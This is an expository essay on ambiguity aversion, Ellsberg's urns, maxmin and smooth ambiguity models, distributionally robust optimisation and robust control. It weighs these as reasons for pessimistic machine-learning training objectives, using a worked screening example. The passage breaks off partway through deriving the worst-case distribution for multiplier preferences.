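# Ambiguity aversion and robust control as reasons for pessimistic training objectives

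## Known error costs and uncertain error rates

Developers usually train a machine learning model to minimise the average cost of its errors on past examples. Pessimistic training instead minimises a cost calculated with less favourable probabilities, so that the model still does tolerably well if costly errors turn out to be more common than the examples suggest. Two older bodies of work offer reasons for this. Decision theorists and economists study ambiguity aversion, a preference for options with known probabilities over otherwise similar options with unknown ones. In robust control, engineers design controllers that still work when the engineers' description of the controlled system is somewhat wrong, and economists have borrowed their methods.

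A pessimistic training objective may be unnecessary when the costs of errors are known. Suppose the people who commission a model have set the cost of a disastrous error at hundreds of times that of a trivial one. Training the model to minimise expected cost, which is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability, already gives the disaster hundreds of times the weight. Whether adding pessimism counts the same worry twice depends on how far the probabilities can be trusted.

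### What training minimises

The training objective is the quantity that a learning procedure minimises when it fits a model to data. Its building block is the loss, a number attached to each pair of prediction and truth. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the "risk" of a model as its expected loss over the whole population of cases. (Economists use the same word for something else, a situation in which the outcome is uncertain but its probabilities are known.) Nobody has the whole population to hand, so developers take n labelled examples and minimise the average over those:

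(1/n) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n)

This is empirical risk minimisation. The textbook adds that expected loss equals average loss on the data plus the generalisation gap, which is defined as the difference between the two. Making the average loss on the data small does not by itself make the gap small.

Loss functions are often only weakly related to harm. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) object that they are commonly abstract measures of the distance between a prediction and the truth. If the loss is instead the real cost, the standard rule is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each possible truth in that case. Elkan (2001) states the rule in this form in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It already produces considerable caution. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card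 transaction even though it is most likely legitimate.

### A screening model

Suppose a model screens cases and can either approve a case or refer it to an expert. Machine learning researchers call referral the reject option. The costs are as follows.

| | Case is safe | Case is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 500 |
| Refer | 1 | 1 |

A referral always costs 1, because the expert's time costs the same whatever the truth is. It is easy to assign different costs to equivalent outcomes by mistake. Elkan criticises a published cost table for bank loans that assigned a cost of 0 to refusing a future defaulter and 1 to refusing a good customer, although the bank keeps the same cash in both cases.

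If p is the proportion of dangerous cases, approval has an expected cost of 500p and referral has a cost of 1. Approval therefore has the lower expected cost when p is below the break-even rate of 1/500, or 0.2%. Elkan's general formula for two classes gives the same rate by dividing the extra cost of a needless referral (1 − 0) by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of a missed danger (500 − 1).

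Experts have labelled 1,000 cases that look the same in the model's inputs, and have found one dangerous case among them. The estimated rate of dangerous cases is 0.1% and the estimated expected cost of approval is 0.5, so a developer who minimises expected cost approves. Empirical risk minimisation gives the same result, because approving all 1,000 labelled cases costs 500 in total, while referring them all costs 1,000.

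If the estimate is right, approval is the better policy. Over 100,000 future cases, approval costs about 50,000 and referral 100,000, so a pessimist who referred everything would waste 50,000. But if the true rate is 0.3%, approval costs about 150,000. The estimate is based on only one dangerous case among 1,000. A second would have put it exactly at break-even, and a third would have reversed the decision.

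The same example shows how a low average cost on the labelled data can hide a generalisation gap. A model given enough detail to memorise individual cases can refer the one dangerous case and approve the other 999, for an average cost of 0.001. It can't recognise new cases, so it approves them all, at an average cost of 500p.

### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) distinguishes risk, where people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases, from uncertainty, where they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. Knight thought this difference had no bearing on conduct in a single isolated decision, and he did not infer that people should be pessimistic under uncertainty. Economists now mostly call Knight's uncertainty "ambiguity", as *Higher-Order Ambiguity Attitudes* (Aygün, Laeven and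 Stadje, 2023) does.

Risk aversion means giving bad outcomes more weight than their known probabilities. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, and Ellsberg's urn experiments made it famous. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with boxes of marbles, where a player picks a box and receives a payoff that depends on the marble drawn.

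To illustrate risk aversion, suppose one box has a certain payoff of zero and the other has a payoff of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have an expected payoff of zero, so someone who cares only about expected payoff is indifferent between them, while a risk-averse player chooses the certain zero.

Ambiguity aversion can appear when the first box stays the same but the other is filled with marbles whose payoffs are undisclosed. A player who was indifferent between the boxes before may now prefer the first. This player is willing to gamble at known odds, but values the undisclosed box according to the least favourable account of its contents.

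Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion apply to different parts of the screening problem. Risk aversion, in its usual form, belongs in the cost table. If the operator regards one loss of 500 as worse than 500 losses of 1, then the entry of 500 is too low, and assuming correctly specified costs means assuming that somebody has already raised it. (Grau-Moya and colleagues also describe a version that penalises the variance of payoffs directly, which is harder to express in a cost table.) Ambiguity aversion concerns the 0.1% rate. Thinking carefully about how bad a dangerous approval would be doesn't tell the operator how often one will happen. So an operator who adds risk aversion to costs that already include it is double counting, but one who doubts the rate isn't obviously doing so.

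Ambiguity aversion and risk aversion also respond differently to evidence. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that learning turns ambiguity into risk. Once a player has drawn enough marbles from the box with undisclosed contents, the candidate accounts of those contents converge, and assuming the worst of them makes no difference. A risk-averse player keeps avoiding the even gamble no matter how much data there is.

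Aversion to risk and doubt about error rates can lead a developer to the same formula. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of worst-case methods, describes a result from mathematical finance under which a large class of risk-averse criteria can be rewritten exactly as worst-case expectations over a set of distributions. The right amount of pessimism still depends on the developer's reason for using the formula, because doubt about a rate should shrink as good data arrive.

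### Why the 0.1% might be wrong

The estimate may be unreliable, both because the sample is small for so rare an event and because the labelled cases may not resemble those the model will be used on.

Knight noticed both problems in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. Even in favourable conditions, he wrote, statistics yield only "a probability as to what the true probability is", and confidence that past proportions will hold in future rests on a further judgement that the figures cannot supply. The first point applies to the count of one in 1,000, where ordinary confidence bounds reach well above 0.2%. The second applies to the source of the 1,000 cases. If experts labelled cases only from one hospital, from last year, or from those already flagged for review, a million more from the same source might give a very precise estimate of the wrong rate. This is distribution shift, a difference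 between the distribution of the training data and that of the cases met in use.

Varshney and Alemzadeh make much the same division for machine learning, and conclude that empirical risk minimisation is not always a sufficient objective when safety is at stake. Training data may come from a different distribution than the one that matters, and developers may be unable to find out how the two differ. Even data from the right distribution may contain almost nothing from its rare regions, so the model's behaviour there depends on its built-in assumptions. Varshney and Alemzadeh limit their conclusion to errors severe enough to count as harms, and accept that the problem is small for systems with very large training and test sets.

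A deployed system handles a finite number of cases, so its actual cost can exceed its expected cost even if the model is optimal. If the true rate of dangerous approvals is exactly 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 approvals will include two or more dangerous cases about 26% of the time. This is risk in Knight's sense rather than ambiguity, because the odds are known. An operator who cannot tolerate this risk should reflect that in the costs they assign to errors.

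Economics has different names for the two doubts about the rate. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) uses "ambiguity" for not knowing how much weight to give each model in a family, and "misspecification" for suspecting that every model in the family is wrong. In the screening example, each candidate rate is a model. A small sample creates ambiguity about which rate is true. Unrepresentative data raise the possibility of misspecification, because every candidate assumes that the labelled cases and the future ones have the same rate.

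### Testing a decision against a set of probabilities

A decision-maker who doubts the 0.1% rate can still use it as the reference distribution, meaning the best single estimate of the probabilities, without fully trusting it. They then test the decision against an ambiguity set, which is a set of distributions around the reference. With only two outcomes, one number determines the whole distribution, so an ambiguity set is a range of rates.

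Suppose the probability of danger is between 0.05% and 0.3%. The expected cost of approval is then between 0.25 and 1.5, while the cost of referral is always 1. A decision-maker who judges each option by its highest expected cost therefore refers. Because the expected cost of approval rises with the probability of danger, the choice depends only on whether the upper end of the range exceeds 0.2%.

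Choosing the decision whose worst expected cost over an ambiguity set is lowest is called distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO. Kuhn and colleagues write it as

minimise over decisions x: the maximum, over distributions P in the ambiguity set, of the expected loss of x under P

(Strictly, they use infimum and supremum, since a minimum or maximum may not exist.) DRO is less pessimistic than planning for the worst single outcome, which they call robust optimisation. The worst outcome of an approval costs 500 however rare it is, so a planner that considers only the worst outcome refers every case as long as danger is possible, and the 1,000 labels have no effect on its decisions.

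Where machine learning researchers use cost, decision theorists state the same rule in terms of utility. They rank each option by its lowest expected utility and pick the one that ranks highest, which is why the rule is called "maxmin". If utility is minus cost, an option's lowest expected utility is its highest expected cost with the sign changed, so maximising the minimum expected utility is the same as minimising the maximum expected cost.

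Where should the range stop? One common answer is to admit every distribution within a chosen distance of the reference distribution, and a common measure of distance is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a reference rate p and an alternative rate q it is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With p at 0.1% and q at 0.3%, the first term is 0.003 × ln 3, or about 0.0033, and the second is about −0.0020. The total is 0.0013.

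| Alternative rate | Relative entropy from 0.1% | Expected cost of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2% | 0.0004 | 1 |
| 0.3% | 0.0013 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.0141 | 5 |

These numbers measure how easily data could tell the two rates apart. Each is the average log-likelihood ratio per case, comparing the alternative with the estimate, when the alternative is true. For a rate of 0.2%, this adds up to about 0.39 over 1,000 cases, so the observations are typically only about one and a half times as likely under 0.2% as under 0.1%. An ambiguity set just large enough to reverse the approval therefore contains rates that 1,000 cases can barely distinguish from the estimate.

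Swapping p and q changes the relative entropy (from 0.0013 to 0.0009 for the pair above), so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. It can also make an ambiguity set exclude rare disasters. If the experts had found no dangerous case among the 1,000, the observed rate would have been zero, and the relative entropy of any positive rate from zero is infinite. An ambiguity set built around that observed rate would exclude every positive rate, however large its radius, and its worst-case expected loss would be zero. Developers can avoid this by starting from a reference rate slightly above zero, or by using another measure that Kuhn and colleagues survey, such as Wasserstein distance. This distance depends on how far probability has to move and can stay finite when the alternative includes outcomes that nobody has yet seen.

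## Ellsberg's urns and maxmin expected utility

The economists' case for judging a decision by its worst-case expected utility began with bets on coloured balls. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out axioms for rational choice and proved that anyone who meets them acts as if they had one probability for every event and maximised expected utility. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people neither meet these axioms nor wish to.

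### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each of them black or yellow. The player doesn't know how many of the 60 are black. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays as follows. (The $100 stakes are those that EconPort, an online teaching library for experimental economics, uses.)

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
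| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The player chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV. Players usually choose I and IV. Bet I wins with a known probability of 1/3, while bet II could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3. Bet IV wins with a known probability of 2/3, while bet III could win with any probability from 1/3 to 1.

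Suppose the player assigns probabilities r, b and y to the three colours. Preferring I to II means that r is greater than b. Preferring IV to III means that b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. Risk aversion can't explain these preferences, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. Whatever utility the player attaches to $100, the bet with the higher chance of winning is the better one in each pair.

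The contradiction requires strict preferences. A player who thinks black is exactly as likely as red is indifferent within each pair, and may pick I and IV just to break the tie. Many later experimenters therefore asked people to put prices or probabilities on their bets as well as choose between them.

The usual choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same consequence in some event, that event should make no difference to the choice between them. The name comes from Savage's example of a businessman who would buy a property whichever party won an election, and who should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. If yellow is ignored, bet III is identical to bet I and bet IV is identical to bet II, so anyone who follows the principle and prefers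 I to II must also prefer III to IV.

People who choose I and IV have a reason to pay attention to the yellow column. Adding yellow to a bet on black turns an unknown number of winning balls into exactly 60, while adding it to a bet on red turns exactly 30 winning balls into an unknown number. Ellsberg regarded their behaviour as deliberate and orderly. In his account, they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they don't actually expect the worst.

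### Ambiguity and compound lotteries

A less flattering explanation is that people who avoid unknown odds are simply bad at combining probabilities. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested this with four urns, each holding ten balls that could be red or black:

- Urn 1 held five balls of each colour.
- Urn 2 held an unknown mixture.
- The number of red balls in urn 3 came from a ticket drawn from 11 tickets numbered 0 to 10.
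- The number of red balls in urn 4 came from one of two tickets, numbered 0 and 10, so all ten balls had the same colour.

Urns 3 and 4 are compound lotteries, in which one random draw sets the odds of another. Multiplying the probabilities through gives a bet on either colour a one-half chance of winning, as in urn 1.

Subjects picked a colour for each urn and named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. In a round with 104 subjects and prizes of 2 Canadian dollars, the average prices for urns 1 to 4 were $1.06, $0.88, $0.93 and $0.95. The averages fell in the same order for 38 other subjects offered prizes of $20. Of the 28 subjects who valued the unknown urn the same as urn 1, 22 also gave urns 3 and 4 that value. Only one of the 114 subjects who valued the unknown urn differently from urn 1 valued urns 3 and 4 the same as urn 1.

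Later experiments found a looser link between ambiguity aversion and failure to multiply probabilities. If the two always occurred together, ambiguity aversion would look like a calculating error, which nobody should build into a training objective. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) found that most ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound lotteries to simple ones. Almost a quarter of the subjects who did reduce them were not ambiguity-neutral, and all of these came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the sample. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that most subjects, including policy makers and students, reduced known compound probabilities when these were simple enough. So at least some people who can do the arithmetic still treat unknown odds differently from known ones.

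Halevy also describes a more sympathetic explanation, developed with Feltkamp. Suppose the prize depends on two draws from the same urn, replacing the ball in between, and the player must bet on the same colour both times. The average winnings are equal for urns 1, 3 and 4, but the spread is not:

| | Both bets win | One wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Urn 3 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
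| Urn 4 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

An ordinary risk-averse player should prefer urn 1 here. People may have learned this preference from the many situations where the same unknown odds apply repeatedly, then carried it over to single draws, where ordinary risk aversion doesn't justify it.

The screening model is an example. Suppose its operator thinks the rate of dangerous cases is 0.05% with probability 8/9 and 0.5% with probability 1/9. The average rate is 0.1%, so the expected cost of 100,000 approvals is 50,000, the same as if the rate were known to be 0.1%. With the known rate, the total would usually fall between 40,000 and 60,000. With the uncertain rate, it will be close to either 25,000 or 250,000. An operator who minds very large totals has good reason to dislike the uncertain rate, but that is risk aversion about the total rather than ambiguity aversion.

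*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2023) reports an experiment in which 708 Americans could win $3 if two balls, drawn with replacement from the same urn, had the same colour. An urn known to hold equal numbers of red and blue balls gives a 50% chance of winning, and any other mixture gives a better chance. With 60% red and 40% blue, for example, the chance is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. An urn with an unknown mixture therefore can't be worse than the known one, yet roughly half the subjects valued the known urn more highly. Further tests suggested that misunderstanding was not the main cause. A worst-case calculation over possible mixtures can't explain this preference, because the worst mixture is exactly as good as the known urn. So part of what experimenters measure as ambiguity aversion has nothing to do with protection against unfavourable odds, which is the only thing a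 developer would want from it.

### Attitudes to unlikely losses

Ellsberg's bets offer moderately likely gains. A dangerous approval is an unlikely loss, and people's attitudes to ambiguity change with both the sign of the outcome and its likelihood. The usual summary of earlier experiments is a fourfold pattern, in which "seeking" means preferring the unknown odds:

| | Moderately likely or likely | Unlikely |
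|---|---|---|
| Gain | Aversion | Seeking |
| Loss | Seeking | Aversion |

*Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) took this pattern from the literature, particularly the survey *Ambiguity Attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015). The survey found mixed results on what moderates these attitudes, which psychological mechanisms produce them and whether they predict behaviour outside the laboratory. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) found the same four attitudes in bets on stock indices.

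The pattern predicts that people are averse to ambiguity about unlikely losses, which would support pessimistic training if harmful model errors are losses of this kind, but there is little evidence for that prediction. Earlier studies had used different methods for gains and losses, so Kocher and colleagues tested 501 subjects with a single design, assigning each to one condition. They reproduced Ellsberg's result for a 50% chance of winning €20, where only 39% of subjects chose the ambiguous bag. For a 10% chance of losing €20, 63% chose the ambiguous bag, the opposite of what the pattern predicts.

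Two thirds of the subjects facing the unlikely loss made choices consistent with neutrality when they worked through a list of alternative odds. Of the 25 who did not, only 28% had chosen the ambiguous bag, and the median subject among the 25 treated that bag as equivalent to a known 15% chance of losing. So the fourfold pattern appeared in a minority of subjects.

A 10% chance is still a hundred times the estimated rate of dangerous cases in the screening example. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, tested chances much closer to that rate. They gave 99 students the chance to win €300, or handed them €300 that they might lose. The outcome depended on a ticket drawn from a bag of unknown contents, where each ticket had a number from 1 to 200. The students chose one to six numbers at a time that would count, so the chances ran from 0.5% to 3% if every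 number was equally likely.

Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu measured each event's matching probability, the known probability of a gain or loss that a person finds as good or as bad as having the gain or loss depend on the event. For someone neutral about ambiguity, the matching probabilities of two separate events should add up to that of the two combined. The sum was generally higher, by a median of 0.15 to 0.45 percentage points for gains and 0.75 to 0.95 for losses. These differences are large for events with chances of one or two percent. About a third of the students were consistently close to neutral, and the rest gave rare events too much weight.

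The students overweighted rare wins as well as rare disasters, so caution about disasters doesn't fully explain their choices. When the researchers used Ellsberg's own test, which compares bets on an event with bets against it, they found only weak ambiguity aversion. People who overweight rare events can also be exploited in a way that cautious people need not be. Someone could sell them an insurance contract in pieces for more than they would pay for the whole.

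Larger studies find ambiguity aversion on average, but attitudes vary widely. In *Off the Charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) tested 2,939 students in 30 countries, using urns with eight numbered balls. To avoid ambiguity, the average student would accept a chance of a gain about 8 percentage points lower, but a chance of a loss only about 3 percentage points higher. For losses, aversion was strongest at the lowest probability tested, 1/8, which agrees with the fourfold pattern. Their best model based on personal characteristics explained about 3% of the variation between individuals.

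von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, followed 2,177 members of a Dutch household panel over six rounds of bets on the stock market, with gains only. Their subjects on average treated a six-month rise of more than 10% as equivalent to a known 36% chance, a fall of more than 5% as another 36%, and the two combined as only 42%. The researchers sorted people into four types, each with 20% to 30% of the sample. One was close to neutral, one averse and one mildly seeking, while the fourth chose too erratically to classify. The near-neutral type had the most education and the best numeracy.

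So people lean slightly towards aversion when the ambiguous event is an unlikely loss, but many people don't, and none of these experiments used a chance as low as 0.1%. A developer who justified a pessimistic objective on the grounds that people are ambiguity averse would need to specify which people they meant. The more serious argument for pessimism rests on axioms.

### The axioms of maxmin expected utility

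In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out how much of expected utility theory can be kept if Ellsberg's choices are allowed. They describe an option as an act, which assigns a consequence to each state of the world, such as "the ball is black" or "the case is dangerous". Acts can be mixed, for instance by tossing a coin to decide which of two bets to hold.

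In this setting, expected utility depends on an axiom called independence. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, state it as follows, for any acts f, g and h and any number δ between 0 and 1:

if f is better than g, then δf + (1 − δ)h is better than δg + (1 − δ)h

Ellsberg's urn illustrates a possible problem with independence. Let f be the bet on red, g the bet on black and h the bet on yellow, and use a fair coin to mix f and g with h. A typical player prefers red to black. By independence, they should also prefer a coin toss between red and yellow to a coin toss between black and yellow. But the toss between black and yellow wins with a probability of exactly 1/3, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls, while the toss between red and yellow could win with any probability from 1/6 to 1/2. These two mixtures are bets IV and III, respectively,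 with their chances of winning halved. Mixing in yellow removes the ambiguity from the bet on black but adds ambiguity to the bet on red, so it does not affect the two bets equally.

Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced independence with two axioms:

- **Certainty independence** keeps the rule above only where h is a constant act, with the same consequence in every state. Mixing a bet with a constant act dilutes it, but can't cancel any of its ambiguity.
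- **Uncertainty aversion** applies when a person is indifferent between f and g. Any mixture of the two must then be at least as good as either. This is a preference for hedging. A player who is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow should be happy to let a coin decide, since the coin turns unknown odds into a known 1/3.

Aygün and colleagues base their definition of ambiguity aversion on a similar idea. An ambiguity-averse person who has no reason to think one state more likely than another would rather lose a given amount of utility in a state where they are well off than in one where they are badly off.

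The remaining axioms are much as before. The person can rank all acts consistently, never prefers an act that is worse in every state, has no sudden jumps in preference, and is not indifferent between everything. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person meets all these conditions exactly when some utility function u and some set C of probability distributions represent their choices, with each act f valued at

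V(f) = the minimum, over distributions P in C, of the expected value of u(f) under P

The set C is closed and convex, so it includes its boundary and every average of its members. The person's preferences determine C uniquely.

We can check that this fits the urn by giving $100 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, so that expected utility equals the probability of winning. Suppose the player thinks the urn holds between 27 and 36 black balls, so the probability of black, b, is between 0.3 and 0.4.

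| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest value over the set |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| II | b | 0.300 |
| III | 1 − b | 0.600 |
| IV | 2/3 | 0.667 |

The player chooses I and IV. Any range of b that extends to both sides of 1/3 gives the same result, so the player need not consider an urn with no black balls. Halevy notes that the axioms don't require the set to include such extreme cases. The contradiction disappears because the two ambiguous bets have different worst cases, b = 0.3 for bet II and b = 0.4 for bet III. The argument that r must be both greater and less than b assumes that the player evaluates both bets with the same distribution, so it doesn't apply.

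In the screening example, suppose the operator knows only that the rate of dangerous cases lies between 0.05% and 0.5%. The expected cost of approval then ranges from 0.25 to 2.5, while referral always costs 1, so an operator who uses maxmin refers. Mixing the two options provides no hedge, because referral is a constant act. Approving a random half of the cases and referring the rest has a worst-case expected cost of 1.75, halfway between the worst cases of the two options.

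Maxmin fits Ellsberg's choices but is a poor description of how people behave. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, a person who uses maxmin still handles known probabilities in the ordinary way, so they should give Halevy's urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price and urn 2 a lower one. Only one of 142 subjects did so, though versions of the theory that leave out known lotteries make no prediction about urns 3 and 4. Maxmin also conflicts with the overweighting of rare gains. It values each gain at its lowest probability in the set, and the lowest probabilities of two separate events can't add up to more than the lowest probability of the two combined. For losses it uses the highest probabilities, which can add up to more than the highest probability of the two combined, so Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu's results for losses fit better.

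### What the ambiguity set means

The range from 0.05% to 0.5% could describe the evidence, by including every rate that the data don't rule out. It could also reflect the operator's attitude, since a more cautious operator would choose a wider range. Bariletto and colleagues, following earlier work by Ghirardato and others, interpret the size of the set in both ways, so a larger set can mean that the decision-maker has less information or is more averse to ambiguity.

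Suppose experts had labelled 10,000 cases and found ten dangerous ones. The estimate is still 0.1%. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate now has an upper limit of about 0.18%, which is below the break-even rate of 0.2%, so an operator who uses that interval as the ambiguity set approves. A 99% interval has an upper limit of about 0.21%, so an operator who uses that one refers. Both operators use maxmin with the same data and cost table. The data determine the interval once a confidence level is chosen, but the choice of level reflects the operator's attitude to ambiguity.

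There is some evidence that people's attitude to ambiguity is separate from their perception of it. In one round, von Gaudecker and colleagues offered bets on winter temperatures and on the stock market. A person's ambiguity aversion carried over fully from one kind of bet to the other, but their insensitivity, meaning how much they under-react to changes in likelihood, carried over less well. The researchers suggest that aversion is a stable preference, while the amount of ambiguity a person perceives depends on what the bet is about.

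Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem does little to help a developer choose a set of priors. It assumes a person who can already rank every possible act, and derives the set from that ranking. A developer with 1,000 labelled cases is still trying to work out how to rank approval and referral. Two developers with the same labels can hold quite different sets and both satisfy every axiom.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms permit pessimism and give it a precise form, but they don't set the amount, which can be zero. Uncertainty aversion requires only that a hedge be at least as good as the acts it combines. Someone who maximises ordinary expected utility is indifferent to hedging, so they meet that condition, with an ambiguity set that contains a single distribution. The operator who puts the rate at exactly 0.1% and approves therefore satisfies the axioms just as well as the one who refers.

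Ellsberg described people who shift their estimates only somewhat towards the worst, which suggests a modest way to build a set. Most of the probability stays where the best estimate puts it, and a small share, ε, can go anywhere. In the screening example, the worst case puts all of ε on danger, which makes the rate 0.1% × (1 − ε) + ε. The operator refers once ε exceeds about 0.1%, which is enough to double the estimated rate. Because the feared event is so rare, a share of probability that would hardly affect a bet on an urn can change the operator's decision.

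### Minimax, alpha-maxmin and the smooth model

Maxmin had a forerunner in statistics. In the 1940s Abraham Wald proposed choosing a decision rule, meaning a plan for what to do after each possible sample, by its worst expected loss:

minimise over decision rules d: the maximum, over all possible states θ, of the expected loss of d when θ is true

Here θ is the true rate of dangerous cases. If every rate from 0 to 100% is possible, then under Wald's rule the operator should refer whatever the sample contains, at a cost of 1 per case. An alternative is to approve if none of the 1,000 labelled cases is dangerous, and refer otherwise. The expected cost of this plan peaks at about 1.025, when the rate is 0.3% and a clean sample is misleading but unlikely. If the rate is 0.01%, the expected cost is about 0.14. By following Wald's rule, the operator gives up a possible saving of 0.86 per case to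 avoid a possible extra cost of 0.025. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version avoids this only if the decision-maker has grounds for excluding the less plausible rates from the set.

Alpha-maxmin softens the rule in a different way, by counting the best case as well as the worst:

V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility of f over C) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility of f over C)

With α equal to 1, this is maxmin. For costs, α multiplies the highest expected cost. In the screening example with rates from 0.05% to 0.5%, approval scores 2.5α + 0.25(1 − α), which exceeds 1 when α is above 1/3. An operator who gives the best case more weight than the worst can still refer, because the worst case is twice as far from break-even.

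Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu point out that the model separates perceived ambiguity from the attitude towards it, which maxmin combines. The set describes how much ambiguity a person perceives, and an α above one half means that they dislike it. The model can also explain why people overweight both rare gains and rare losses. One difficulty is that a single decision doesn't show whether the set or α is responsible. An operator with an α of 0.7 and the range above behaves as if the rate were 0.365%, and so does a maxmin operator whose range stops at 0.365%. Another difficulty is that a person with a low α can reject a hedge. If every mixture is possible in Ellsberg's urn, a person with an α of 0.4 values a bet on black at 0.4 and a bet on yellow at 0.4, but values a coin toss between the two bets at only 1/3.

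Maxmin and alpha-maxmin both ignore how plausible the distributions inside the set are. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji gave each distribution P a weight μ(P), the decision-maker's own probability that P is the true one:

V(f) = the sum, over distributions P, of μ(P) × φ(expected utility of f under P)

The function φ represents the person's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is linear, the weights average the distributions into one, and the result is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, low expected utilities count for more than their weights alone would imply, and the person is ambiguity averse.

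For costs, the equivalent is a convex function that exaggerates high expected costs. The operator in the earlier example gives a weight of 8/9 to a rate of 0.05% and 1/9 to a rate of 0.5%. Approval has an expected cost of 0.25 under the lower rate and 2.5 under the higher one.

| Function applied to expected cost | Score for approval | Score for referral | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | Approve |
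| Squared | 0.75 | 1 | Approve |
| Cubed | 1.75 | 1 | Refer |

Higher powers bring the choice closer to maxmin over the two rates, but the weights still matter at any fixed power. If good data cut the weight on 0.5% from 1/9 to 1/100, the cubed score for approval falls to about 0.17 and the operator approves. A maxmin operator who keeps 0.5% in the set still refers.

This flexibility requires the operator to supply the weights, and maxmin was attractive partly because it doesn't need any. An operator who has weights could also average the two rates to get 0.1%, and approve. Halevy makes this point about weights that are known objectively, such as the tickets for urns 3 and 4, where he sees no behavioural reason for a person to treat the two stages of chance differently. The operator's dislike of a 250,000 total might supply such a reason, if the cost table doesn't already reflect it. Multiplier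 preferences, which economists took from robust control, discount implausible distributions without assigning them probabilities, by penalizing each one for its distance from the reference distribution.

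## Robust control and multiplier preferences

The idea of penalising implausible distributions came from engineers. A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into adjustments, as an autopilot does with an aircraft's heading, and engineers derive it from a mathematical model of how the system responds. According to Hansen and Sargent's *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (2001), control theorists before about 1975 assumed that this model was correct, but then found that some of their controllers performed much worse than they should have. From the mid-1970s they developed robust control, which tests a controller against every model close to the original one.

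A common version starts from a linear model:

next state = A × current state + B × control + C × random shock

The shock has a mean of zero. To represent errors in the model, the designer imagines an opponent who can shift that mean by v standard deviations. The shift can depend on past states, so it can imitate dynamics that the model leaves out. The shifted model has a relative entropy of v²/2 from the original, and the opponent is penalized for each unit. The designer looks for the controller that does best against this opponent, which is a device for finding where a decision rule is fragile.

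Risk-sensitive control reached the same mathematics from a different worry. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the designer minimises

(1/s) × ln(expected value of exp(s × total cost))

The designer is averse to risk when s is positive and seeks it when s is negative. As s approaches zero, the formula becomes ordinary expected cost. The survey *Ergodic Risk-sensitive control* (2023) credits Jacobson with discovering that these problems correspond to games between two opposing players. Peter Whittle developed the subject in the 1980s, and Glover and Doyle connected it to robust control.

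### The multiplier criterion

Hansen and Sargent brought the method into economics, where it became known as multiplier preferences. Stated for costs, it gives each decision the score

V = the maximum, over distributions P, of (expected cost under P − θ × relative entropy of P from the reference distribution)

and chooses the decision with the lowest score. The symbol θ stood for an unknown rate in Wald's rule, but here it is the price of one unit of relative entropy, measured in the same units as the costs. If θ is infinite, the opponent can't afford any change and V is the ordinary expected cost. As θ falls towards zero, V approaches the cost of the worst outcome that the reference distribution allows.

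The maximum has a closed form. Suppose outcome i has cost c_i and a reference probability of p_i, and the opponent changes that probability to q_i. The opponent maximises

Σ q_i c_i − θ × Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

while keeping the sum of the q_i at 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must not change the total. This requires ln(q_i / p_i) to equal c_i/θ minus a constant that is the same for every outcome. The worst-case distribution is therefore

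q_i = p_i × exp(c_i/θ) / Z, where Z = Σ p_j exp(c_j/θ)

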